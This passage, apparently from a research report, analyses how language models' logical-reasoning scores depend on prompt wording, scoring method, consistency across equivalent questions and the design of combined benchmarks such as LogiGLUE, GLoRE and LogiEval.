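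Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 paraphrases of each prompt written by GPT-4o. They scored the results twice, once by option probability or fixed matching rules and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under option probability ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when Gemini judged the answers.

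They also checked whether the models' ranking stayed the same from one prompt to another. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between rankings, which is 1 if the order never changes and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Each row compares the same models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Probability or fixed rules | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
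| OpenBookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The result for MATH supports the paper's explanation. The matching rules for that benchmark recognise different ways of writing the same number or formula, and the ranking was as stable under these rules as under a judge. On GPQA Diamond, however, the order of the four models still changed a good deal under the judge. The correlation for this benchmark rises to 0.90 when the paper includes three commercial models, but these were the stronger models on ARC-Challenge, and a wide gap between strong and weak models makes any ranking look more stable.

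The paper reports that Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, as scored by the judge, had a range of 17 points and a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across 12 scores. Both figures can't be right, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The range is probably the mistake, since a separate comparison of two judge models also gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

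The experiment also changed how the models answered, as well as how they were scored. Under option probability, a model never writes an answer, whereas the judge reads a complete reply. Hua and colleagues say that rigid methods miss correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which fits the results on benchmarks with written answers. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, option probability involved no written answer to misread, and the models may have done better with the judge because they could reply in their own way. Either explanation would make the older rankings unreliable, since Alzahrani and colleagues also relied on option probability. But the 12 prompts kept the content of each task unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test whether models still favour options in certain positions when a judge scores them.

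A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. Human readers checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, the model was right under some prompts and wrong under others. These changes largely cancelled out in the overall score.

None of the six benchmarks tests logic, and none of the seven models is a reasoning model. In logic, scoring can't explain every effect of wording. In Song and colleagues' true/false test, rewording the question sharply raised GPT-3.5's score. The model had scored low under the first wording mostly because it rejected correct answers, not because its replies were unreadable.

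Epoch AI compared how four widely used evaluation programs run GPQA Diamond on a reasoning model. All four present the same questions, but their instructions and default temperatures differ.

| Program | Asks for step-by-step thinking | Requested form of the answer | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | Last line "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |
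| OpenAI's gpt-oss program | No | A letter | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | Last line "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |

With different prompts and temperatures, gpt-oss at high effort averaged between 74% and 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when Epoch AI kept the same program. The test could still easily miss a real three-point difference between prompts, because the margin of error for a score of 77% on 198 questions is about six points either way. For this model and this test, the results do rule out anything like the 65-point range that Gemma 2 showed under option probability. The choice of hosting company mattered more than the prompt in Epoch AI's tests, partly because some companies returned errors or incomplete replies that counted as wrong answers.

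## Does a high score mean consistent answers to equivalent questions?

A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to logically equivalent versions of a question. Most papers ask each question in only one version, so their scores don't measure consistency. Suppose models A and B both answer 75% of questions correctly in each of two wordings. Model A misses the same questions in both wordings, so it gets both answers right for 75% of questions and never contradicts itself. Model B misses different questions in each wording, so it gets both answers right for only 50% of questions and contradicts itself on the rest. A paper that scores each answer separately would rate the models as equal, but one that requires both answers to be right would put model A 25 points ahead.

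### Counting pairs of answers

Jiang and Zhai made such pairs the basis of competence-based evaluation, the method they proposed in October 2026. They ask each yes/no question in two equivalent wordings and sort the pairs of answers into three groups:

- *R* is the share of pairs with both answers right.
- *D* is the share with both answers wrong.
- *U* is the share with exactly one answer right.

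The three shares add up to 1, and they determine both of the usual measures:

accuracy = *R* + *U*/2

consistency = *R* + *D*.

A pair in *U* has one right answer, so it adds half its weight to accuracy. A pair in *D* has two wrong answers, which must be the same because the questions are yes/no, so it counts as consistent.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine *R*. If a model scores 80% on each wording, *R* can be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many errors fall on the same questions. Readers who also know the consistency can calculate *R* exactly, because *R* = accuracy − (1 − consistency)/2.

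Consistency on its own is also a poor measure. A model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent, and random guessing produces 50% consistency. When Jiang and Zhai switched off four small components of Qwen3-8B, its consistency rose from 81% to 93%, but its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59% on the original wording and from 59.5% to 52% on the other.

They therefore also report consistency corrected for chance. If a model answers "yes" to a share *q* of the questions, two unrelated answers agree with probability *e* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and the corrected value is (consistency − *e*)/(1 − *e*). On their longest standard problems, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were almost equally consistent, at 67.3% and 67.0%. Their corrected values differ more, at 0.30 and 0.16, because GPT-5 favoured one of the two answers more strongly.

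Some papers use "consistency" in a different sense. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to mean how steadily a model ranks its own solutions to a single question.

### A queue described in two ways

Jiang and Zhai's main test uses the line of people described earlier, with 4 to 1,024 names. The second wording turns some premises around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles the names and sentences again. The test has 200 pairs at each of nine lengths. In the basic test, six models answered only "yes" or "no", with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum.

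The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 at the two extremes.

| | 4 names | 1,024 names |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (*R*) | 97.0% | 56.8% |
| Both wrong (*D*) | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| One right (*U*) | 2.5% | 32.7% |
| Accuracy | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| Consistency | 97.5% | 67.3% |

At 1,024 names, accuracy is 56.8 + 32.7/2, or about 73%, and consistency is 56.8 + 10.5, or about 67%. Three papers could therefore correctly report 73%, 67% and 57% for the same replies.

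A model can have similar average scores on two equivalent wordings and still answer many pairs inconsistently. Across all lengths, GPT-5 Mini scored 70% on the original wording and 72% on the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. But it got only the original wording right in 278 of the 1,800 pairs and only the other right in 314, so its answers were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs.

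Some of these contradictions arise because a model's answers vary from run to run, even when the wording stays the same. Jiang and Zhai measured this variation by sending the original prompts twice.

| Model | Same answer to the identical prompt | Same answer to the other wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 83.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.0% | 72.1% |
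| GPT-5 Mini | 75.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% | 57.3% |

Most of the disagreement among GPT-4.1's answers appears only when the wording changes, but about three quarters of GPT-5 Mini's appears even when the prompt stays the same. If a paper reported only the last column, GPT-5 Mini's disagreement would seem to come from the wording, when most of it is random variation.

Turning the premises around lowered accuracy more than reordering them did. GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% on the original wording, 93.2% when only the order of the premises changed, and 84.1% when every premise was turned around. Word choice also mattered. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", the logic stayed the same, but GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original wording fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%, putting it ahead of GPT-4.1.

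These problems require less reasoning than their length suggests. Each question is about the two people at the ends of the line. The person at the front appears in only one premise, which puts them in front of a neighbour, so a model that finds this premise can answer without following the whole chain. A model that fails at 1,024 names may therefore have failed to find or interpret a sentence in a long text.

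Jiang and Zhai also tried the method on generated rules, closer to those in RuleTaker. They compared two wordings, "If a and b, then c" and "c holds whenever a and b hold". With 32 rules, all eight models tested scored within four points of chance on the original wording. Across all numbers of rules, each model's accuracy on the two wordings differed by less than two points, yet the models contradicted themselves on 18% to 32% of the pairs.

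### More reasoning and longer queues

GPT-5.4 did much better on the queue problems when it could reason before answering. The table gives its results for up to 1,024 names and, from a separate test, for 2,048. The "both right" column is calculated from the other figures.

| Length and effort | Original wording | Other wording | Consistency | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1,024 names, none | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 69% |
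| 4 to 1,024 names, low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 95% |
| 4 to 1,024 names, medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98% |
| 4 to 1,024 names, high | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99% |
| 2,048 names, none | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 47% |
| 2,048 names, low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 50% |
| 2,048 names, medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% | 57% |
| 2,048 names, high | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 63% |

In an evaluation that stopped at 1,024 names, GPT-5.4 at medium or high effort would appear both accurate and consistent. At 2,048 names, the model at high effort still answered 94% of questions correctly in their original wording, but it got both answers right for only 63% of the pairs. No reply hit the token limit. Low effort was the most consistent setting at this length, because the model gave the same answer to about 90% of all questions, whether or not it was right.

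Jiang and Zhai also changed how they reworded the problems at 2,048 names. In the shorter problems for this test, all the reversed premises came from one end of the queue, while at 2,048 names they scattered the reversed premises at random. When they did the same in the shorter problems, GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 82.6% to 74.9% on the reworded questions. The new procedure may therefore explain part of the fall at high effort. It can't explain the smaller fall on the original wording, which it didn't affect.

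### Rewriting questions with the laws of logic

Other researchers rewrite existing benchmark questions. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, took questions that come with first-order formulas and changed the formulas using one of 20 rules that preserve the logical content. A language model then translated the changed formulas back into English. This is a form of metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that compares a program's outputs on related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output.

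The table shows the four kinds of change and how often the six tested models gave a different answer afterwards.

| What changes | Example | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Adding "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |
| Names and properties | "Social media application" becomes "property P" | 33.1% |
| Form of a statement | "All A are B" becomes "everything is either not A or is B" | 24.8% |
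| Set of premises | Reordering the premises or repeating one | 16.3% |

The next table shows each model's results on 3,091 pairs, with chain-of-thought prompting and no solved examples. The last three columns add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Model | Original question right | Both right | Answer changed | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5% | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
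| GPT-5.2 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4% | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 56.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 52.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 score the same on the original questions, but their scores differ by four points when a model must answer both the original and the rewritten question correctly. Solved examples improved results. With examples and chain-of-thought, DeepSeek Reasoner answered both questions correctly in 69.8% of pairs, up 13 points. But every model scored 10 to 14 points lower when it also had to answer the rewritten question correctly.

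Zhou and colleagues attribute nearly all the changed answers to faulty reasoning, but the rewritten questions may simply be harder. The figures for GPT-5.2 partly support this objection. It answered 73.3% of the original questions correctly, and in 10.3% of the pairs its first answer was wrong and its second was different. Even if all those second answers were right, its accuracy on the rewritten questions would be only 67.1%, about six points lower. Some of the new sentences are also in unnatural English. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), a later paper about the software, includes a conclusion about a gas field near Baku that contains the words "x bears relation SoutheastOf to baku".

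A more serious objection is that many of the source questions may come with wrong formulas. FOLIO supplied 2,673 of the 3,091 pairs, and Brunello and colleagues found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the instances in its validation set. Each question is rewritten from its formula rather than its English text, so if the two differ, the rewritten question may have a different correct answer, and a good reasoner should change its answer too. This might help explain why changes to the set of premises had the least effect, since reordering or repeating premises doesn't require a new translation.

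Zhou and colleagues checked their results, but not for this problem. They sampled 360 changed answers and had GPT-5.4 compare the new English sentences with the new formulas. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 cases, and people who checked those 54 found five false alarms. Nobody checked the other 306 by hand, and comparing the new sentences with the new formulas can't reveal that an old formula was wrong. The reported false-alarm rate of 1.38% is therefore probably too low.

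### Five versions of an easy question

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) generated their own questions instead of using FOLIO, and checked them by hand. Their benchmark has 350 families of five questions. In one family, the basic question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that the ground is wet if it is raining. Another version states the rule as "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Of the other three, one uses a double negative, one asks whether the ground is *not* wet, and one puts the question in the passive voice. A family counts as correct only if all five answers are right.

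| Model | Basic question right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, high effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4 Mini and o4-mini are almost level on the basic questions but 37 points apart on whole families. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini got both the basic question and its passive version right in 98.7% of cases, but got both the basic question and its reversed-rule version right in only 72.4%. The reversed-rule question is logically equivalent to the basic one, but it is harder for people as well as models. It requires the extra step of seeing that dry ground would contradict the fact that it is raining.

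GPT-5.4's overall family score stayed about the same with high reasoning effort because gains on some families offset losses on others. On families with several stacked negatives, its score rose from 50% to 94%. On the 50 families about "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20% because the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. Excluding those 50 families, reasoning raised the score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

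Gu and Chen count all 119 answers as errors and describe them as excessive caution. Their paper doesn't print any of these questions, so readers can't check the answer key. In first-order logic, "all unicorns have horns" doesn't imply that some unicorn has a horn, because there may be no unicorns. If the questions require this kind of inference, "Cannot be determined" could be the better answer.

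### How much of the gap comes from the stricter rule?

A score that requires correct answers to every version of a question can never be higher than the average for single answers, so a lower score doesn't by itself reveal a new weakness. For comparison, a model that answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, with its errors falling at random, would get all *k* versions of a question right with probability *aᵏ*.

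Gu and Chen's results for each type of rewriting imply that GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning, answered about 91% of all 1,750 questions correctly. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get all five questions right in about 62% of the families (0.91⁵), close to its actual score of 60.3%. The 39-point gap between its scores on the basic questions and on the families therefore has two ordinary causes. The other versions are harder, and the model has more chances to fail on five questions than on one.

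Newer models show a similar pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from November, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts in families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts in a family right. If errors were scattered at random, that second score would be 85% to 92%. The prompts in a family are closely related but not equivalent, and 73% of the wrong answers involved images, so this is only indirect evidence about logic.

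The stricter rule is still useful, for example, to someone who relies on a model for many related decisions and needs to know how often all of them will be right. But showing that a model contradicts itself unusually often requires comparing the result with its average accuracy over all versions, not just its accuracy on the easiest one.

### Separating rewriting from random variation

In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (October 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues tried to rule out random variation and difficulty as explanations for changed answers. They generated problems from if-then rules and rewrote the rules in equivalent forms, with double negatives or with "not A, or B" in place of "if A, then B". When each step used a randomly chosen form, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems. That was about 20 percentage points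 more than when they answered the original problems twice.

The models' accuracy also fell, by up to 20 points, so greater difficulty must account for some of the changes. To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues compared the rewritten versions with one another. Qwen answered the mixed version and the "not A, or B" version differently on 19.2% of the problems. Between these two versions, 12.5% of o3's answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. If one version were simply harder, most changes would go in one direction.

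This is good evidence that a difference in difficulty isn't the main cause of disagreement between two rewritten versions. It is weaker evidence against random variation. Qwen's answers varied by only 2.6% between runs, but Liu and colleagues measured this on the original problems, which are easier. A model that is less sure of its answers to rewritten problems may vary more between runs. Running the rewritten problems twice would show whether it does.

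Explaining the laws of logic in the prompt hardly helped. Gemini's score on the mixed version rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%. The training method affected consistency much more than accuracy. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of problems in two ways, by showing it worked solutions or by rewarding correct final answers. The two models scored 63.5% and 62.7% on the mixed version, but the one trained on worked solutions changed its answer on 19.0% of the problems and the one rewarded for correct answers did so on 37.1%. When the researchers also gave the second model a coded diagram of each problem's logical structure, that rate fell to 16.6% and its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

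### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, even if it would give the same answer to a reworded question. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced FineLogic, which scores each written step in three ways. A step is valid if it follows from the statements it uses, relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, and atomic if it applies only one rule of inference. A solution passes only if every step does.

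The table compares these scores with accuracy on the generated dataset FLD. All the models except the trained Llama received solved examples.

| Model | Correct answers on FLD | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 7.6% | 56.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.3% | 13.1% | 33.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on English solutions | 67.5% | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |

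A different model did best on each of the first three measures. DeepSeek R1 gave the most correct answers, the trained Llama wrote the most fully valid solutions, and GPT-4o wrote the fewest unnecessary steps. Llama's training included solutions from FLD itself, so it had learned how to set out steps in the expected form. That may explain its lead in validity as much as better reasoning does.

A model can score low on validity even when most of its steps are valid, because one invalid step fails the whole solution. If a solution has 15 steps and each is valid 87% of the time, the whole solution will be valid only about 12% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini judged the steps, and it was right about more than 98% of the 200 that people checked. If it wrongly rejected 2% of valid steps, a perfect 15-step solution would still fail about a quarter of the time. That effect is too small to explain a score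 of 13.1%, but it would lower the score of a model that reasoned almost perfectly. Human proofs also do badly when every step must pass. Only about half of the FOLIO proofs that Ansari and Liza checked passed at every step.

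## What do combined benchmarks make uniform?

Many published scores conflict because each research group sets up its own test. A combined benchmark avoids some of these conflicts by using one procedure to test models on many datasets. LogiGLUE, GLoRE and LogiEval all do this, but they make different things uniform. LogiGLUE and GLoRE still report different scores for GPT-4 on the same two datasets.

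### Why Luo and colleagues built LogiGLUE

Luo and colleagues begin with three papers whose findings conflict. The 2020 RuleTaker paper reported nearly perfect scores, while the papers on FOLIO and on TaxiNLI, an NLI dataset, found that logical reasoning was still hard for language models. Luo and colleagues attribute the conflict to different benchmarks and task formats.

In an earlier version of their paper, they offered this as "one plausible explanation", but in the current version they credit it to the earlier studies. The RuleTaker paper appeared before the other two, so it can't have explained a conflict with them.

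Luo and colleagues converted the 24 datasets in LogiGLUE to a single text-in, text-out form, so a model that reads and writes text can take all of them. Many older models couldn't switch between formats, because a model built for NLI had three fixed outputs and one built for four-option questions had four.

### One form for four formats

In the common form, every item has a context, a question and an expected answer. Multiple-choice, true/false and NLI items, but not free-form ones, also list the permitted answers. The first row of the table is an example from the LogiGLUE paper, and the other rows apply the paper's rule to one item of each remaining format. The multiple-choice and NLI items come from the dataset that *LogiQA2.0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) published in both formats.

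| Format | Context | Question | Listed options | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | Someone can't cut down a tree with an axe because "it is too thick". | "It" more likely means the tree, because a thick axe might fail. | False, True | False |
| Multiple choice | Medieval Arab poets can't have cared about Aristotle's theory of poetry, because they had no Arabic translation of Homer. | Which option, if true, strongly supports this? | Four statements | Some medieval Arab translators had Homer's poems in Greek. |
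| NLI | A software company employs three Cantonese, one Beijinger and three northerners. Four people only develop software and two only sell products. | There may be 7 to 12 people. | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | "Not entailed" |
| Free-form answer | Timothy goes hunting with his son James. James has a brother, John. | How are John and Timothy related? | None | Father |

The answer in the first row is inferred from the wording. The statement's reason is about a thick axe, which supports the opposite reading of "it".

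In the NLI row, the conversion rule lists three labels, but LogiQA 2.0 has only "entailed" and "not entailed", so its answer isn't among the options. Someone has to change the options or the answer key, and that decision affects the score.

Luo and colleagues used ten of the datasets for training and the other fourteen to test whether a model can handle unfamiliar material. Versions of AbductionRule, CLUTRR, RuleBERT and LogiQA appear in both groups, so the separation is incomplete. Training on the first group raised Flan-T5's average score on the fourteen test datasets from about 39% to 55%. On the ten test datasets with no version in the training group, the average gain was only about four points.

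### GPT-4's results by type of reasoning

Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a random 20% of the questions from the fourteen held-out datasets. They conclude that language models do best at abductive reasoning, less well at deductive reasoning and worst at inductive reasoning. For GPT-4, they report averages of 73.59% on deductive datasets and 31.55% on inductive ones. The individual scores in the same table average 75.10% and 27.53%, but the order stays the same.

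The ranking depends on very few datasets. Of the fourteen, eight are deductive, three inductive, two mixed and one abductive. One of the inductive datasets has just 32 questions, so a 20% sample contains about six. One more correct answer would raise the score on that dataset by about 17 points and the inductive average by more than five. GPT-4 scored 9% on another inductive dataset, CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relations. Without CLUTRR, the inductive average would be about 37%.

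The answer format also varies with the type of reasoning. All three inductive datasets require free-form answers, while six of the eight deductive ones offer a list of options. GPT-4's low inductive score could therefore come partly from the format, which is the factor Luo and colleagues blame for conflicts between earlier studies.

Averages of their scores for a small Llama 2 model on the full test sets show how easily the order can change.

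| Llama 2 7B | Abductive (1 dataset) | Deductive (8 datasets) | Inductive (3 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain-of-thought prompting | 31.3% | 46.6% | 37.6% |
| With chain-of-thought prompting | 54.9% | 47.5% | 30.3% |

Abductive reasoning is the model's weakest type under one prompt and its strongest under the other. LogiEval also contradicts part of the ranking, since all seven reasoning models it tested scored higher on inductive questions than on deductive ones. These models were newer and answered exam questions, so both studies may be right about the models and questions they tested. Neither study supports a general ranking of the three types of reasoning.

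### The comparison that LogiGLUE lacks

To measure the effect of format, a researcher has to put the same problems in several formats, as Song and colleagues did with their 300 deductive problems. Each dataset in LogiGLUE has only one format, so comparing formats also means comparing datasets. If GPT-4 scores higher on NLI than on free-form answers, the cause could be the format, the subject matter, the length of the proofs or the quality of the answer key.

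Liu and colleagues made the NLI version of LogiQA 2.0 from its multiple-choice version. Because the two share source material, comparing them would have been a better test of whether format matters, but LogiGLUE includes only the NLI version. LogiGLUE's results are compatible with an effect of format, but they would look much the same if only the choice of dataset mattered.

The common form can't settle the question either, because it standardises the layout of a problem but not the task. The model still has to judge one statement in a true/false item and produce its own answer in a free-form item. An earlier version of the paper states that consistent input rules out differences in performance caused by different inputs. That is true of layout, but the number of options and the meaning of the labels are also part of the input.

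### GLoRE and LogiEval

GLoRE's 12 datasets contain 72,848 questions. Five datasets are multiple choice, four are natural language inference (NLI), and three ask for "yes" or "no", although one of those three also allows "neutral". Liu and colleagues kept the three task types separate and wrote one set of instructions for each. They tested models with no solved examples and with one, two or five examples drawn at random from each dataset.

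GLoRE and LogiGLUE also differ on which datasets test logic. LogiGLUE leaves out MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset, because its questions depend on unstated background knowledge. GLoRE includes TaxiNLI, a set of MultiNLI questions with new annotations. A model that is good at everyday inference but poor at strict deduction could do better on GLoRE than on LogiGLUE for this reason alone.

LogiEval, released in 2025, has the same first author as GLoRE. Liu and colleagues fault GLoRE for lacking "a unified representation". They took new questions from exams instead of merging existing datasets, and kept each question in its original English or Chinese to avoid translation errors. Each question has one label for its task format, such as syllogism or blood relations, and another for its reasoning type. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, proposed the reasoning type, three people reviewed it, and the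 majority decided.

The two labels let readers break down a score in two ways, but they don't separate the effects of format and reasoning. "Task format" in LogiEval mostly means the kind of problem. A syllogism differs from a blood-relations question in content as well as form, and no question appears in two formats. Liu and colleagues attribute the models' strong exam results to "format-specific optimization", but their data can't rule out that some kinds of problem are easier.

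The overall LogiEval score also depends heavily on textual entailment questions, which make up 3,402 of the 6,235 questions (55%). "Essential part" questions make up less than 1%. Two models with the same overall score could perform very differently in the smaller categories.

### GPT-4 on ReClor and LogiQA 2.0

LogiGLUE and GLoRE both report GPT-4 results for ReClor and LogiQA 2.0.

| | LogiGLUE | GLoRE |
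|---|---|---|
| ReClor score | 76.00% | 87.20% |
| ReClor questions | About 100 | 500 |
| LogiQA 2.0 score | 89.95% | 72.25% |
| LogiQA 2.0 format | NLI | Four options |
| LogiQA 2.0 questions | About 650 | 1,572 |
| Reasoning before the answer | Chain-of-thought prompt | Not requested |
| Form of a multiple-choice answer | Probably the text of the option | A letter |

GPT-4 did worse in LogiGLUE on ReClor but better on LogiQA 2.0, so a generally stricter or more helpful procedure can't explain both gaps.

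Sample size alone doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4's two ReClor scores. LogiGLUE's score of 76% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so sampling may have widened the gap. But both papers list 500 ReClor questions in total, almost certainly the same ones, because the answers to the official test set aren't public. GPT-4 got 436 of them right in GLoRE. If it had given the same replies in LogiGLUE, a random sample of 100 would contain 76 or fewer correct answers less than once in a thousand draws, so something else must have changed GPT-4's answers or the way the researchers scored them.

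Chain-of-thought prompting alone is unlikely to have caused the 11-point gap, because it raised GPT-4's average in GLoRE from 66.34% to 68.47%. But it makes replies harder to score. Pattern matching found no answer in 8.2% of the chain-of-thought replies in Molfese and colleagues' study, and a similar failure rate in LogiGLUE would account for most of the gap. The true/false prompt in the LogiGLUE paper lists its options without letters. If the ReClor prompts did the same, GPT-4 had to answer with a whole sentence, which is harder for a program to match than a letter.

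The wording of the LogiGLUE prompt may also have lowered GPT-4's score on ReClor. Under that prompt, the model must answer "only based on the context", but many ReClor questions require it to choose a new fact that would strengthen or weaken an argument, and that fact is in the options. GLoRE used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and LogiGLUE may have used a different one. The published scores don't separate the effects of the prompt, the answer extraction and the model version.

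Other measurements suggest that the LogiGLUE figure is the unusual one. Xu and colleagues reported 88% for GPT-4 on ReClor. When Liu and colleagues typed 100 of its questions into the ChatGPT website and read the replies themselves, GPT-4 got 92 right.

The gap on LogiQA 2.0 is larger, at almost 18 points, but easier to explain. Sampling error contributes little, because the margins of error are only about two points on each side. The main difference is that the model judges one statement in an NLI item but picks the best of four in a multiple-choice item.

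Suppose that a model judges any single statement correctly 89.95% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that it answers a four-option question by judging each option separately. It gets all four judgements right with probability

0.8995⁴ ≈ 0.65.

The model can also answer correctly after misjudging an option. If it accepts two options, it can guess between them, and if it rejects all four, it can guess among them all. Guessing this way raises its score to about 79%. A model with the same ability in both formats could therefore score 89.95% on the NLI version and anything from 65% to 79% on the multiple-choice version, depending on how it handles its own contradictory judgements. GPT-4's 72.25% is in the middle of this range.

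The usual correction for chance does not account for occasional mistakes on single options, so it would turn the two scores into 0.80 and 0.63, leaving a gap of 17 points.

The calculation shows that the two scores needn't conflict, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was equally good at both tasks. The NLI test set has 3,238 items, about two for each multiple-choice question, and converting the questions may have changed how difficult they were. In the NLI item about the software company, the premises don't rule out additional employees, so a model can reject the upper limit of 12 without working out the smallest possible number. The original exam question presumably offered several ranges and required the model to find the correct one.

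### What a common form leaves open

With a shared set-up, every model receives the same layout and instructions through the same interface, and every score is an accuracy. This makes comparing two models on the same dataset more reliable than comparing numbers from two papers. Comparisons between datasets, or between collections, remain much less reliable.

Even when datasets share a layout, differences in their labels can cause errors. Flan-T5 scored 52.66% on the NLI version of LogiQA 2.0 before training on LogiGLUE's ten training datasets and 23.13% afterwards, well below the chance level of 50%. The trained model had probably learned to write labels such as "neutral", which are correct in other NLI datasets but never in this one. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it could tell which conclusions followed.

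Sharing instructions across datasets probably created a fault in GLoRE. One prompt describes a set of facts and rules and offers three answers, "Yes", "No" and "Neutral", with "Neutral" meaning that the information doesn't settle whether a statement is true or false. FraCaS needs this third answer, but the answer keys for the versions of RuleTaker and ProofWriter that GLoRE uses contain only "Yes" and "No", because those versions follow the closed-world assumption.

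Liu and colleagues print a ProofWriter example in which the cow and the rabbit are big, but no fact or rule establishes whether the dog is. If a question asked whether the dog is big, the answer under the prompt's definition would be "Neutral", but the closed-world answer key would list "No". GPT-4 would be marked wrong for following its instructions. This may partly explain why it scored only about 60% on both datasets. A breakdown of how often it answered "Neutral" would show how large the effect was.

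LogiEval is similarly unclear about what counts as a valid conclusion. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators three choices, valid, invalid and uncertain, and an example marked invalid, with the premise "All birds fly" and the conclusion "Penguins fly". A reader who adds the fact that penguins are birds would call the conclusion valid, and one who uses only the stated premise could call it uncertain.

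A combined score also hides the chance level. In GLoRE, guessing among the labels in each answer key would average about 32.2% over the 12 datasets. Two open models, versions of LLaMA and Falcon, averaged 32.34% and 32.28% without solved examples. Liu and colleagues infer that the two have comparable logical reasoning abilities, but random guessing would produce about the same averages, so the scores provide very little evidence about either model's reasoning.

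A combined benchmark's average also depends on how it weights each dataset. GLoRE counts every dataset equally, whether it has 230 questions or 35,891. GPT-4's average is 66.34% by this method. It would be about 54% if every question counted equally, because HELP, the dataset on which GPT-4 did worst, supplies almost half the questions. A reader who compares GLoRE's average with another collection's needs to know which method each one uses.

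Finally, evaluations that share a metric can still extract answers in different ways. Luo and colleagues note that Flan-T5 writes answers in a fixed form that a program can read easily, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write free text. Llama 2 did poorly at first, and its scores improved when the researchers used ConceptNet, a database of related words, to accept synonyms of the expected answer. This is probably fairer to Llama 2 than exact matching, but its score then depends partly on how broadly the researchers defined a synonym.

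## Which shared procedures would make results comparable?

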